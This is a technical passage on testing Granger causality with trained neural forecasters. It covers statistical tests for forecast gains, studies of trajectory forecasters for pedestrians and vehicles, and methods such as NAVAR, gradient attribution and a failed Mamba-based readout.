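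Researchers still disagree about a property that Stokes and Purdon call receiver independence, which means that Granger causality from X to Y does not depend on Y's internal dynamics. In $Y_t = a\,Y_{t-1} + 0.4\,X_{t-1} + N_t$, with X and N independent white noise of variance 1, adding past X to a forecast based on past Y reduces the error variance from 1.16 to 1.00 whatever the value of $a$. But if someone holds X at 1, the expected value of Y settles at 0.8 when $a$ is 0.5 and at 8 when $a$ is 0.95. Stokes and Purdon object that neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as an oscillation at some frequency, and that a measure that ignores the receiver's dynamics cannot do so.

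Barnett and colleagues reply that Granger causality was meant to measure directed information flow, a statistical relation between recorded signals, rather than mechanism, and that researchers who want to study the circuit should use methods that fit explicit models of it. Faes and colleagues also find the property reasonable, and show that combining the causal measure with the receiver's own spectrum gives the share of the receiver's activity at each frequency that comes from the sender. Stokes and Purdon answer that investigators who need to interpret their data will read "information flow" as mechanism anyway.

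Barnett and colleagues are right about the definition, but they concede that even a correctly calculated forecast gain describes only the signals, which limits its use for causal inference. They also list noise, sampling rates and aggregation as remaining challenges. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* tested Granger causality on simulated brain regions with known excitatory and inhibitory connections and found that its relationship to the true connection parameters is "frequently broken".

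## Forecasters that fall short of the best possible prediction

A forecast gain can mislead even if the analyst has recorded every relevant series, at every step and without error. The theorem applies to the best possible forecasts with and without the past of X, but the analyst has two trained forecasters, each with some loss above the best possible. This excess loss can create a false gain if it is larger in the forecaster without X, or hide a true gain if it is larger in the one with X.

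Makansi and colleagues list optimal prediction among the assumptions for interpreting forecast gains as causal. Gade and Rodu (2023), in *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality*, call it unattainable in practice. The analyst therefore needs to know which of the two forecasters loses more accuracy from a given shortcoming.

### Shortcomings and the errors they cause

The table gives error variances for five invented cases in which the noise in Y has variance 1. In each pair, the first number is for the forecaster without the past of X, and the second is for the forecaster with it.

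| Shortcoming | Does X act on Y? | Best possible forecasts | Trained forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| too little data | yes | 1.16, 1.00 | 1.17, 1.27 |
| linear forecaster in a nonlinear system | no | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| lag window too short | no | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.78, 1.00 |
| penalty on the coefficients | no | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.21, 1.07 |
| process changed after training | yes | 1.16, 1.00 | 1.16, 1.64 |

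The first case is the earlier example $Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.4\,X_{t-1} + N_t$. An analyst who doesn't know the delay fits it on 200 steps with 40 lags of X. Thirty-nine of those coefficients should be zero, but least squares gives each one a small random value, and together they add more error than the one useful lag removes. As a rule of thumb, estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ steps multiplies the error variance on new data by $n/(n-k)$. The forecaster with X has 42 coefficients and the other has 2, so too little data mostly hides true gains. With 2,000 steps, the error variance would be 1.16 without X and 1.02 with it.

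In the second case, W is a recorded series of white noise, $Y_t := W_{t-2}^2 + N_t$, and X stores the square of W one step late, $X_t := W_{t-1}^2$. X does not influence Y, but it helps a linear forecaster predict Y even though W is among the inputs, because the forecaster cannot compute the square itself. A restricted class of functions can also hide a real influence, as when Y depends on the square of X.

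The third case uses the logger from the previous section, with $X_t := Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t := 0.8\,Y_{t-3} + N_t$. If the forecaster uses only the last two steps of each series, its inputs include $Y_{t-3}$ only as $X_{t-2}$. Removing X then makes the forecast less accurate, even though X does not influence Y. A short window also hides a true influence if X acts on Y at a longer delay than the window covers.

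Engineers often reduce overfitting through regularisation, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose $Y_t := 0.9\,Y_{t-1} + N_t$ and X is a second, identical record of Y. A *ridge* penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, might shrink the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.7. Given both records, the fit splits the weight between them because this makes the penalty smaller, and the total rises to 0.79. The forecast improves although the copy contains no new information. Penalties are more familiar for hiding weak influences. A *lasso* penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, can set the coefficients of weak influences to exactly zero. Gade and Rodu warn that the strength of the penalty is hard to choose and that different values may produce vastly different links.

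In the last case, the coefficient on $X_{t-1}$ was 0.4 during training and is −0.4 afterwards. X influences Y throughout, but the old coefficient makes the forecast worse than a coefficient of zero would. This happens whenever the true coefficient drops below half its training value, even if its sign stays the same.

*SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests road traffic forecasters on scenes in which drivers react to an emergency vehicle. The best learned forecaster had an average error of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. The learned forecasters were trained on recordings of ordinary highway or city driving, which explains part of the gap. Their failure is not evidence for or against drivers making way for a siren.

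An intervention also changes the process, since it can produce combinations of inputs that were rare in training. Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal forecasting* that a forecaster's expected loss on ordinary data can differ significantly from its loss under intervention, even without hidden common causes.

Finally, neural network training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different losses. This noise can create a false gain or hide a true one.

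### Testing whether a gain is real

An analyst can look for a gain in accuracy on the data used for fitting (*in-sample*) or on later data (*out-of-sample*). The F-test is in-sample and corrects for the number of coefficients. In the first case of the table, its statistic would be about 1.8 against a threshold of 1.5, so it would usually find the influence that the out-of-sample comparison misses.

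That correction depends on knowing how much a given number of useless coefficients lowers the training error, and nobody has a formula for this that covers neural networks in general. Gade and Rodu note that a large enough network can fit almost any relationship in-sample, even between unrelated series, so they prefer out-of-sample tests.

The standard out-of-sample test is the Diebold-Mariano test of 1995. It subtracts the second forecast's loss from the first's at each test step, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic that can be used with many loss functions. Values beyond about ±2 suggest that one forecaster is better.

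In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Francis Diebold objects that researchers use the test to compare models, though he and Roberto Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts. He recommends full-sample methods for choosing between models, and considers it largely false that out-of-sample testing is the best protection against overfitting. The example above supports him for small linear models, but held-out data remains the more practical safeguard for large networks.

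Granger comparisons pose a further problem because the two models are nested, meaning the smaller one is the larger one with the coefficients on X set to zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show that if X is useless, the larger model should have higher out-of-sample error, because it estimates coefficients whose true value is zero. Testing for equal errors is therefore biased against finding a gain from X.

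Their correction adds back the noise. Let $\hat Y^g_t$ be the forecast without X and $\hat Y^f_t$ the forecast with it. The adjusted difference at each step is

$$(Y_t - \hat Y^g_t)^2 - (Y_t - \hat Y^f_t)^2 + (\hat Y^g_t - \hat Y^f_t)^2 = 2\,(Y_t - \hat Y^g_t)(\hat Y^f_t - \hat Y^g_t).$$

As the right-hand side shows, the test measures whether the larger model moves the forecast from the smaller model's value toward the actual outcome. In the first case of the table, with another 200 steps for testing, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would be about −1, while the Clark-West statistic would be about 3.2, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. The average adjusted difference is about 0.32, twice the true gain of 0.16, so it is useful for testing but not for estimating the gain. Clark and West report that with normal critical values the test rejects slightly less often than its nominal rate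 when X is useless.

The two tests can disagree because a causal analyst wants to know whether the past of X would help a forecaster with unlimited data, while an engineer wants to know whether it helps a model fitted to the data at hand. In the first case of the table, it would help the forecaster with unlimited data but doesn't help the fitted model, so the engineer should drop X, but the analyst should not conclude that X has no influence.

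In the forum post *DMARIANO*, Clark adds that the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is conservative for short-horizon forecasts from nested models. If the test still favours the larger model, that model is probably better in practice too. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the test statistic so that the test also covers models that may overlap.

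Gade and Rodu give both models the same number of inputs by shuffling the rows of X in time and refitting the model, instead of dropping X. In the first case of the table, the error variance would be about 1.47 with 40 shuffled lags and 1.27 with the real ones, so the gain would be visible again. Their method differs from permutation importance, which does not refit the model.

Retraining importance averages the same loss differences, so it has the same difficulty. Zheng and Raskutti approximate its distribution by a normal distribution with variance $\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon^2 - \epsilon_{-j}^2)/n$, where $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_{-j}$ are the errors of the best forecasts with and without feature $j$. If the feature is useless, the two errors are identical and the variance is zero, so the approximation breaks down under the null hypothesis that a significance test assumes.

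They compare retraining importance with the *generalised covariance measure*, which predicts both the target and the feature from the other inputs and averages the product of the two errors, much like the Clark-West product. In linear models the covariance measure always has the higher signal-to-noise ratio. By their formula, retraining importance needs about 3.3 times as many cases to match it when the feature is independent of the others and has a coefficient of 0.4, and the feature and the noise both have variance 1. But the covariance measure misses some nonlinear influences, such as $Y = X^2 + N$ with X symmetric around zero.

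None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training a network. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet, which forecasts the paths of road users, with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The average error was 1.203, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. If a version without some feature varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 0.017 from seeds alone, so a gain of 0.03 could be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each would reduce that standard deviation to 0.008. Ablation avoids this noise because it tests the same trained model with and without the feature, but its result may not hold if the model is trained again.

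### Forecasting walkers, cars and basketball players

Makansi and colleagues examined whether published forecasters use the interactions their designers meant them to learn. They chose Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet, which all summarise the target's own past, represent each neighbour's effect as an edge in a graph, and combine the two to forecast the target's path.

The researchers removed a neighbour by cutting its edge, without changing the trained weights, and removed the target's own past by replacing it with the record of someone standing still. They then computed Shapley values for the forecast error, using log loss for the forecasters that give probabilities and distance error for PECNet. Most neighbours are irrelevant at any moment, so the researchers took the highest-scoring neighbour in each case and averaged these scores over the dataset. As a control, they added a random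 agent from another scene or time, which could not have influenced the target.

Besides the pedestrian scenes of ETH-UCY, they used the Stanford Drone Dataset, with more than 11,000 walkers, cyclists and others on a campus; nuScenes, with more than 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore; and SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players. The table shows the distance error of the best of several predicted paths. Errors can be compared only within a row.

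| Forecaster | Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet | SportVU | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 4.78 | 7.49 |

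On the three standard datasets, the target's own past accounted for nearly all the accuracy, and the forecasters scored about the same with real neighbours as with random ones. However, removing the neighbours raised Social-STGCNN's log loss on ETH-UCY from −1.05 to −0.95, while its distance error did not change. The distance error counts only the best of several guesses, so it can stay the same even when a forecaster loses information that made the right path more probable.

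On the basketball data, real neighbours scored clearly higher than random ones. Trajectron++Edge, the researchers' own variant, learns a separate edge for each neighbour instead of pooling neighbours of the same type. Its gain from neighbours is 2.71, against 1.76 for the original. But only 0.08 of the difference comes from better forecasts with neighbours, and the other 0.87 comes from worse forecasts without them (7.49 against 6.62). Every basketball scene has ten players and a ball, so a scene with one player was probably unlike anything in the training data. A forecaster retrained without neighbours might do much better than either model did without them, and the true gain from neighbours would then be smaller than 1.76 or 2.71.

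Makansi and colleagues interpret their scores by an asymmetric rule. If there are no hidden common causes and no instantaneous effects, a positive score suggests an influence. A score near zero may mean that there is no influence or that the model never learned to use it. Only if someone knows from another source that the influence exists does a zero score show that the model has failed. The caution about zero is right. The positive half of the rule needs a further condition, which the basketball results may violate: the forecaster must also do about as well as possible without the neighbour. (Replacing basketball neighbours with random ones from other games, instead of removing them, led to the same conclusions.)

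### Interaction in newer forecasters

Later models for driving do use information about neighbours. Jost and colleagues tested five of them and scored each neighbour by its Shapley value for log loss. They then measured the distance error with all neighbours, with only those that helped according to this score, and with none.

| Forecaster | Dataset | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
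| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 9% to 28%. On nuScenes, both newer models gained accuracy from neighbours while Trajectron++ gained none, which suggests that the Trajectron++ result was due at least partly to the model. The newer results also come from ablations, so they may overstate the gain.

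The middle column is part of the researchers' evidence that many neighbours mislead the models. It needs care because they used the true outcomes to identify the helpful neighbours, and dropping the harmful ones would then lower the error even if every neighbour's effect were random. Their comparison of training seeds is stronger evidence of a problem. Repeated forecasts from one trained QEANet mostly agreed on which neighbours helped, but five copies trained with different seeds agreed barely more than chance would predict. A high score for a particular car therefore mostly reflects one training run.

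*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) checks forecasters against human judgement. Five people per scene marked every road user that might affect a self-driving car, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, 13% of those present were relevant. Deleting all the others changed the error by 25% to 38% per scene, depending on the model. The average error rose much less, from 0.376 to 0.395 for the model MultiPath++, because the error fell in many scenes. Deleting the relevant road users improved that model's forecast in 42.7% of cases.

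Overfitted models reacted more strongly to the deletions, and models with more training data reacted less. Some forecasts went off the road once the irrelevant cars were gone, which suggests that the models had used those cars to infer where the road was, even though they had a map. Parked cars would then improve the forecasts without influencing anyone.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the people who labelled the scenes ignored indirect influence, and that several individually irrelevant neighbours can matter together. They used a simulator of walkers who avoid collisions, so they could measure a walker's true effect by deleting that walker and running the scene again. They compared this effect with the change in each forecaster's output when they removed the same walker from its input.

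Six forecasters estimated the effects of neighbours with errors of 0.02 to 0.05 for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct influences and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect ones. One of them, examined more closely, usually underestimated the effects. The low errors for irrelevant neighbours are weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster that ignored every neighbour would have no error there. The forecaster with the most accurate paths had the largest errors on real influences, so better forecasts on average do not guarantee that a model has learned the interactions.

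For pedestrians, the benefit of modelling neighbours remains uncertain. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) reports that Social LSTM, a network with a component for neighbours, does no better on ETH-UCY than the same kind of network without that component. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) reports that a network that learned interactions from data alone was generally the worst version tested, while versions that assumed road users were independent were often among the better ones. With little training data, a well-chosen rule about who yields to whom could help, so the interactions were probably present but hard to learn.

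### When other series help at all

The same issue arises in general forecasting, where engineers must decide whether to predict each series from its own past or from that of all the series. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, compared both versions of four forecasters, averaging results over five seeds. On seven standard datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, the single-series version was more accurate in 21 of 28 comparisons. On six datasets generated from coupled equations, such as those of a double pendulum, the version using all the series was more accurate in 18 of 24.

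They also tuned the length of the lookback window, which many studies fix at 96 steps. Single-series forecasters did best with 96 steps in 11% of cases, whereas forecasters that used all the series did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55%. A longer history of one series can apparently replace some of the information in the others. A fixed short window can therefore make the other series look more useful than they are, as in the third case in the table of shortcomings.

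Pairwise Granger tests with 30 lags were significant for 61% of pairs in the standard datasets, far more than the 5% expected by chance. But the average F statistic was only 2.5, compared with 335 in the coupled systems. Real links can evidently be so weak that estimating them adds more error to a forecast than they remove. If a forecaster does worse with extra series, that is therefore poor evidence that the series do not interact.

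The coupled systems are deterministic, like the two simulated species discussed earlier, so an optimal forecaster with a long enough exact record of one variable would usually gain nothing from the others. The trained forecasters did gain from the others, which made the influence between variables detectable, but only because their windows and training data were limited.

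## Reading causal links from one trained network

Granger's comparison needs two forecasters for every candidate cause, one that includes the candidate and one that leaves it out. With 100 series and a separate network for each target, this requires training 100 networks on all the series and another 9,900 with one candidate removed, one for each ordered pair. Averaging over five training seeds would raise the total from 10,000 networks to 50,000. Many methods therefore train once and infer every link from the finished network. They usually measure how the network uses an input, which is good evidence that the input improves the forecast only under some conditions.

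### Switching off whole inputs

Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, train one network per target on the past of all the series, with a penalty that can disconnect a series completely. The first layer of the network multiplies each input by a set of weights. Let $W_j$ be all the first-layer weights attached to series $j$, at every lag. Training minimises

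$$\sum_t \left(Y_t - g(\text{past})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W_j \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the network's forecast and $\lVert W_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the group. This is a *group lasso* penalty.

Each training step first adjusts all the weights to reduce the forecast error. It then subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each group, and sets the whole group to zero if its size was below that amount. If the amount is 0.08, a group of size 0.50 shrinks to 0.42 and a group of size 0.05 becomes zero. A series whose group is zero cannot affect the forecast, and Tank and colleagues take this as the absence of Granger causality. Raising $\lambda$ removes more series, and the order in which they are removed gives a ranking.

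Their main test was Lorenz-96, a simulated model of the atmosphere in which the variables form a ring and three neighbours drive each one. They measured AUROC, the probability that a true link ranks above an absent one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 1,000 time steps, the method scored 0.99 in a mildly chaotic version and 0.92 in a strongly chaotic one. A variant that penalises longer lags more heavily scored about 0.94 whether the network received 5, 10 or 20 lags, while the score with the plain penalty fell from 0.89 to 0.84 over the same range.

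If a series' weights are all zero, the forecast certainly ignores it. The converse can fail because, as Tank and colleagues point out, nonzero weights can cancel one another further into the network. A more serious difficulty is that the penalty changes which inputs are worth using. Suppose that V and W are white noise and both drive Y, while X records a noisy mixture of them one step earlier than Y does:

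$$X_t := 0.6\,V_{t-1} + 0.6\,W_{t-1} + N^X_t, \qquad Y_t := V_{t-2} + W_{t-2} + N^Y_t$$

V, W and $N^Y$ have variance 1, and $N^X$ has variance 0.28, so X has variance 1 too. X does not influence Y, and an optimal forecaster given V and W does not use X. The table gives the coefficients of a linear forecaster that minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

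| Penalty | Coefficient on V | Coefficient on W | Coefficient on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

As soon as the penalty is above zero, X gets a nonzero coefficient, because one coefficient on X can partly replace the coefficients on the two true causes. As the penalty rises, the coefficients on both true causes reach zero before the one on X does, so the false link ranks first. More data would not help, because these are already the coefficients for an unlimited recording.

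The penalty covers only the network's first layer. If the network uses ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, dividing the first layer's weights and offsets by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing the forecast. The effect of a given $\lambda$ therefore depends on how training treats the later layers.

Tank and colleagues also applied a recurrent version to motion-capture recordings of two people exercising, with 54 joint angles and positions at 2,024 time points. They found links between the right and left knees in both directions, which they consider intuitive because the knees take turns leading. But the person's intention to run in place drives both knees and is not recorded, so it is a hidden common cause of the kind that produces such two-way links.

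*Mask2Cause*, the forecaster that Muhammad and colleagues used to compare squared error with log loss, applies the same idea to a transformer, a network in which each input gathers information from the others through attention weights. One matrix of gates between 0 and 1, shared by all layers, controls which series can pass information to which. Training fits the gates together with the forecast and penalises their sum, and the learned gates are the graph. No separate interpretation step is needed, but the graph still depends on which series were recorded. In linear simulations, a hidden common cause raised the gates between the series it drove.

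### Adding up separate contributions

Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, restrict the forecaster instead. Their method, NAVAR, forecasts each target as a sum of separate contributions:

$$\hat Y_t = \beta + \sum_i c_{i,t}, \qquad c_{i,t} = f_i(\text{past of series } i)$$

The analyst rescales every series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One network per source series computes that series' contribution to every target. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the contributions. A link's score is the standard deviation over time of the source's contribution $c_{i,t}$ to the target, since an irrelevant series should contribute a constant.

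Bussmann and colleagues argue that this structure makes a second fit unnecessary. Granger's definition requires a forecast made without series $i$, and they obtain one by leaving $c_{i,t}$ out of the sum. Let $e_t$ be the error of the best additive forecaster, and suppose $c_{i,t}$ has mean zero. Leaving out $c_{i,t}$ changes the error to $e_t + c_{i,t}$. These two terms are uncorrelated, because otherwise rescaling the contribution would lower the loss. The expected squared error therefore rises by the variance of the contribution, which is the square of the NAVAR score.

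A Granger comparison refits the model without the input, so the model can adjust how it uses the other inputs, and the error rises less than when the input's contribution is simply deleted. If the forecaster is linear with a coefficient of 0.4 on an input of variance 1, deleting the contribution raises the squared error by 0.16. If the other inputs can predict 90% of that input's variance, retraining without it raises the error by only 0.016. The two methods agree only when the input is unrelated to the others. A NAVAR score is a form of ablation, so it measures how much the trained network uses an input.

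The additive model also cannot represent influence that depends on two series jointly. In the exclusive-or system, where Y is 1 if exactly one of two coin tosses was 1, the best additive forecast is always 0.5, so both causes score zero even though together they determine Y. The model can, however, represent interactions between lags of the same series. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' simulations, $Y_t$ was the product of $X_{t-2}$ and $X_{t-4}$ plus noise, and the score rose only at those lags.

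The restriction can help when recordings are short. On the DREAM3 gene networks, whose recordings have only 21 time steps each, NAVAR scored between 0.59 and 0.72 AUROC. Tank and colleagues' networks had scored 0.51 to 0.64 in another team's runs. On simulated nonlinear systems, NAVAR scored 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for an ordinary linear autoregression. On a climate benchmark with linear dynamics, it scored 0.80, while a method that averages linear regressions over resampled data scored 0.95.

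### Which predictor does suffrage need?

Researchers who read NAVAR scores as regression coefficients can draw the wrong conclusion about which inputs matter. To show this, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Beyond Coefficients*, used the Varieties of Democracy project's yearly expert ratings of 139 countries on 16 indicators. They trained NAVAR with eight years of lags on data from 1990–2019 and tested it on 2020–2024. They then removed one input's contribution to the forecast of suffrage and compared the forecasts with and without it using a Diebold-Mariano test.

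| | Equal protection | Equal access |
|---|---|---|
| NAVAR score | 0.0056 | 0.0065 |
| Loss with all contributions | 0.5766956 | 0.5766956 |
| Loss with this contribution deleted | 0.5767076 | 0.5766984 |
| Rise, from the two losses above | 0.0000120 | 0.0000028 |
| Rise, as printed in the paper | 0.0000176 | 0.0000026 |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | 5.54 | 1.02 |

Equal access has the higher score, but deleting it made no significant difference to forecast accuracy, while deleting equal protection did (p ≈ 0.000000015). Kuskova and colleagues therefore call equal protection "forecast-necessary" and equal access dispensable, but they do not claim that either causes suffrage.

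Deleting the necessary input raised the loss by only 0.002%, from 0.57670 to 0.57671. A large test statistic here means that the difference was consistent across countries and years, but a consistent difference can still be negligible. The table also shows that the printed difference for equal protection does not match the printed losses, and the gap is too large to be due to rounding.

The procedure also does not test whether an indicator is necessary, because Kuskova and colleagues did not retrain the network after deleting indicators. They attribute gaps between score and necessity partly to other indicators standing in for the deleted one, which cannot happen in a frozen additive network. The other contributions stay unchanged, so deleting one of two identical inputs still harms the forecast. They list the lack of retraining as a limitation but defend it as suited to an additive model.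 That defense holds only for unrelated inputs, and they describe many of the indicators as correlated with one another.

Something else must explain why the score and the deletion disagree. For the best additive forecaster, the rise in loss from deleting an input is the square of its score, so the two would rank the inputs in the same order. If the score is a standard deviation, as it is described in the caption of the paper's score matrix (a formula elsewhere in the paper makes it a variance), the squares are about 0.000032 for equal protection and 0.000042 for equal access. The measured rises are smaller and in the opposite order. The penalty on contributions, changes in the world after 2019, or chance in five years of test data could cause that. A loss of 0.577 is also high for standardised indicators that barely move from year to year, which suggests the forecaster is some way from the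 best possible. The paper reports only two of the 240 possible links between indicators, so it doesn't show how often the two measures disagree.

A score also doesn't show the shape of a relationship. Suppose X is normal with variance 1 and has three possible contributions: $0.5x$, a step from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, and $0.83|x|$. All three have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they would get the same NAVAR score. Raising X from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the first, nothing to the second and 0.83 to the third. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) recommends reporting the whole curve. To draw it, the analyst sets every lag of the source series to a value $x$, leaves the other inputs unchanged, averages the change in forecast over all time windows, and repeats this for a range of values. The curve shows more than the score about what the network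 learned, but Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge say explicitly that it remains a predictive relationship.

### Gradients, attention and clamped inputs

Other methods take an ordinary forecaster, with no special penalty or structure, and examine it afterwards. One way is to use gradients. The gradient of a forecast with respect to an input is the change in the forecast per unit of a very small change in that input. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove a theorem that connects gradients to the causal graph. Write $p$ for the true probability density of $Y_t$ given the recorded past. An arrow from $X_{t-\ell}$ to $Y_t$ exists if and only if

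$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(Y_t \mid \text{past})}{\partial X_{t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

The assumptions are close to those of Theorem 10.3: no instantaneous effects, faithfulness, enough lags, and no hidden variables that create dependence between the target and series that do not cause it. The densities must also be differentiable, which excludes yes-or-no series like the decisions at the pedestrian crossing.

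This theorem is about the true density and does not mention transformers. Wang and colleagues say that any model that fits the conditional distribution would do. The title therefore goes further than the proof. The optimal-prediction condition is that the transformer has learned the right density, and only experiments can address whether it has.

Wang and colleagues approximate the theorem in several ways to build their graph. They train with squared error, so their version responds only to changes in the average of Y. They replace the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a forecast backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They then average the absolute results and keep the $k$ highest-scoring inputs for each target, which gives every series $k$ causes, even one that has none.

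The method's F1 score averaged 0.62 across their simulations. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found, and 1 is perfect. The best rival scored 0.37, PCMCI 0.35, a full Granger test 0.13 and guessing 0.04. In simple linear systems the older methods did well with less data. The transformer overtook them in nonlinear and changing systems as the number of samples grew towards a million. Few real recordings are that long, and the dairy prices in the section on hidden common causes covered fewer than 180 time points. With hidden variables the transformer reported more false links and its score fell. Instantaneous effects also produced false links. In both cases the researchers improved the graph by running an older method that started from the transformer's links.

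Gradients have one advantage over a forecast gain, which is that an optimal forecaster's gradient equals the coefficient in the assignment. In the linear example above, the gradient with respect to the input stays at 0.4 however well the other inputs predict it, while the gain from retraining falls from 0.16 to 0.016. But the coefficient becomes harder to estimate as the inputs become more redundant. When the others predict 90% of the input's variance, the coefficient's standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be if they predicted none, and training may produce a quite different split of the weight. Hidden common causes make the gradient misleading, as they do the gain. In the first example of the section on hidden common causes, X has no influence, but the gradient of the best forecast with respect to X is 0.5.

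A transformer computes attention weights anyway, and they show how much each position draws on the others, but Wang and colleagues found that in deep transformers they contained little information about the true graph. By the second layer, each position already holds a blend of several series, so a large weight on a position does not necessarily mean the model relies heavily on the series that position started from. In a single-layer transformer, the attention weights are computed before any blending, and they recovered the graph much more accurately.

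A third approach treats the forecaster as a black box. *Causal-INSIGHT*, by Redden, Wang and Li (2026), sets one series to an extreme value at one moment, runs the frozen network again, and records how far each forecast moves and when. The size of the largest movement scores the link, and its timing gives the lag. For any pair of series, the method keeps only the stronger direction, so it cannot report mutual influence. The networks it examines also receive the other series' present values, which can reveal a dependence but often not its direction. Redden and colleagues describe the result as the structure that the predictor relies on, and claim nothing about the process behind the data unless the usual assumptions hold, a limit that applies to every readout in this section.

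### A readout that failed its controls

Good results on simulated data can come from something other than the method under test. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, report how their own idea failed. They had trained Mamba, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, to forecast the next value of every series. One matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, compresses the series into a few internal variables, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, turns internal variables back into forecasts. The product

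$$S = \left|W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}\right|$$

has one entry for each ordered pair of series, and early experiments suggested that large entries marked true causal links.

The first control removed everything between the two matrices, leaving a linear forecaster whose coefficients are exactly the entries of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. This is a linear Granger model with one lag and a limit on its complexity. It matched or beat Mamba on all six synthetic datasets. On a small chaotic system with three variables, it scored 0.94 AUROC, while Mamba scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. The original success therefore did not come from anything specific to Mamba.

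Then came tuned competitors. In 48 comparisons with short recordings, the bottleneck recovered the graph better than the best tuned linear regression in 6 and forecast better in none. The usual winner was Lasso, a regression with the lasso penalty described earlier. In another simulation with 20 series, Lasso scored 0.98 and the bottleneck 0.73. On Lorenz-96 with 10 variables and 1,500 steps, the results were:

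| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.986 |
| pairwise Granger test | 0.979 |
| tuned Lasso | 0.974 |
| linear bottleneck with several lags | 0.916 |
| Mamba weight product | 0.722 |

(On climate recordings Mamba came out near the top, but that ranking depended on which links counted as true, as a later section explains.)

In an early experiment, adding interventions (recordings in which an experimenter had overwritten one of the series) improved the bottleneck's graphs far more than Lasso's in all 12 settings, with p-values below 0.00001. But the added recordings also made the dataset larger. When Lade and colleagues added a comparison group with the same number of extra steps and no interventions, they found that about 60% of the advantage came from the larger sample. The original experiment had given the same answer with 5 seeds and with 20, because neither run included this control.

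The remaining advantage depended on the type of intervention. The experiments had replaced a series with fresh random numbers at every step. When the researchers instead held it at a constant value, which is the textbook intervention, only 3 of the 12 settings showed a significant advantage, and the average advantage was 0.002. With random replacement, Lasso got worse because the overwritten values contain no information about the series' causes, so a regression that tries to predict them is fitting noise. An analyst should drop the overwritten steps when that series is the target and keep them when it is a candidate cause.

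Lade and colleagues regard the remaining gain as robustness to corrupted targets. This may understate it slightly, because random replacement is what a randomised experiment does, and some benefit for any method would be unsurprising. Either way, the gain is not specific to the bottleneck. Under the same matched comparison, the bottleneck gained 0.026 to 0.054 AUROC, while the pairwise Granger test gained 0.040 with 20 series and 0.095 with 30. Two other narrow findings still favour the bottleneck. With 20 or 30 series, it gained about 0.07 AUROC more than Lasso did from extra recordings without interventions. In a single setting with 20 series, 300 steps and mild nonlinearity, it beat tuned regressions by 0.12 on average.

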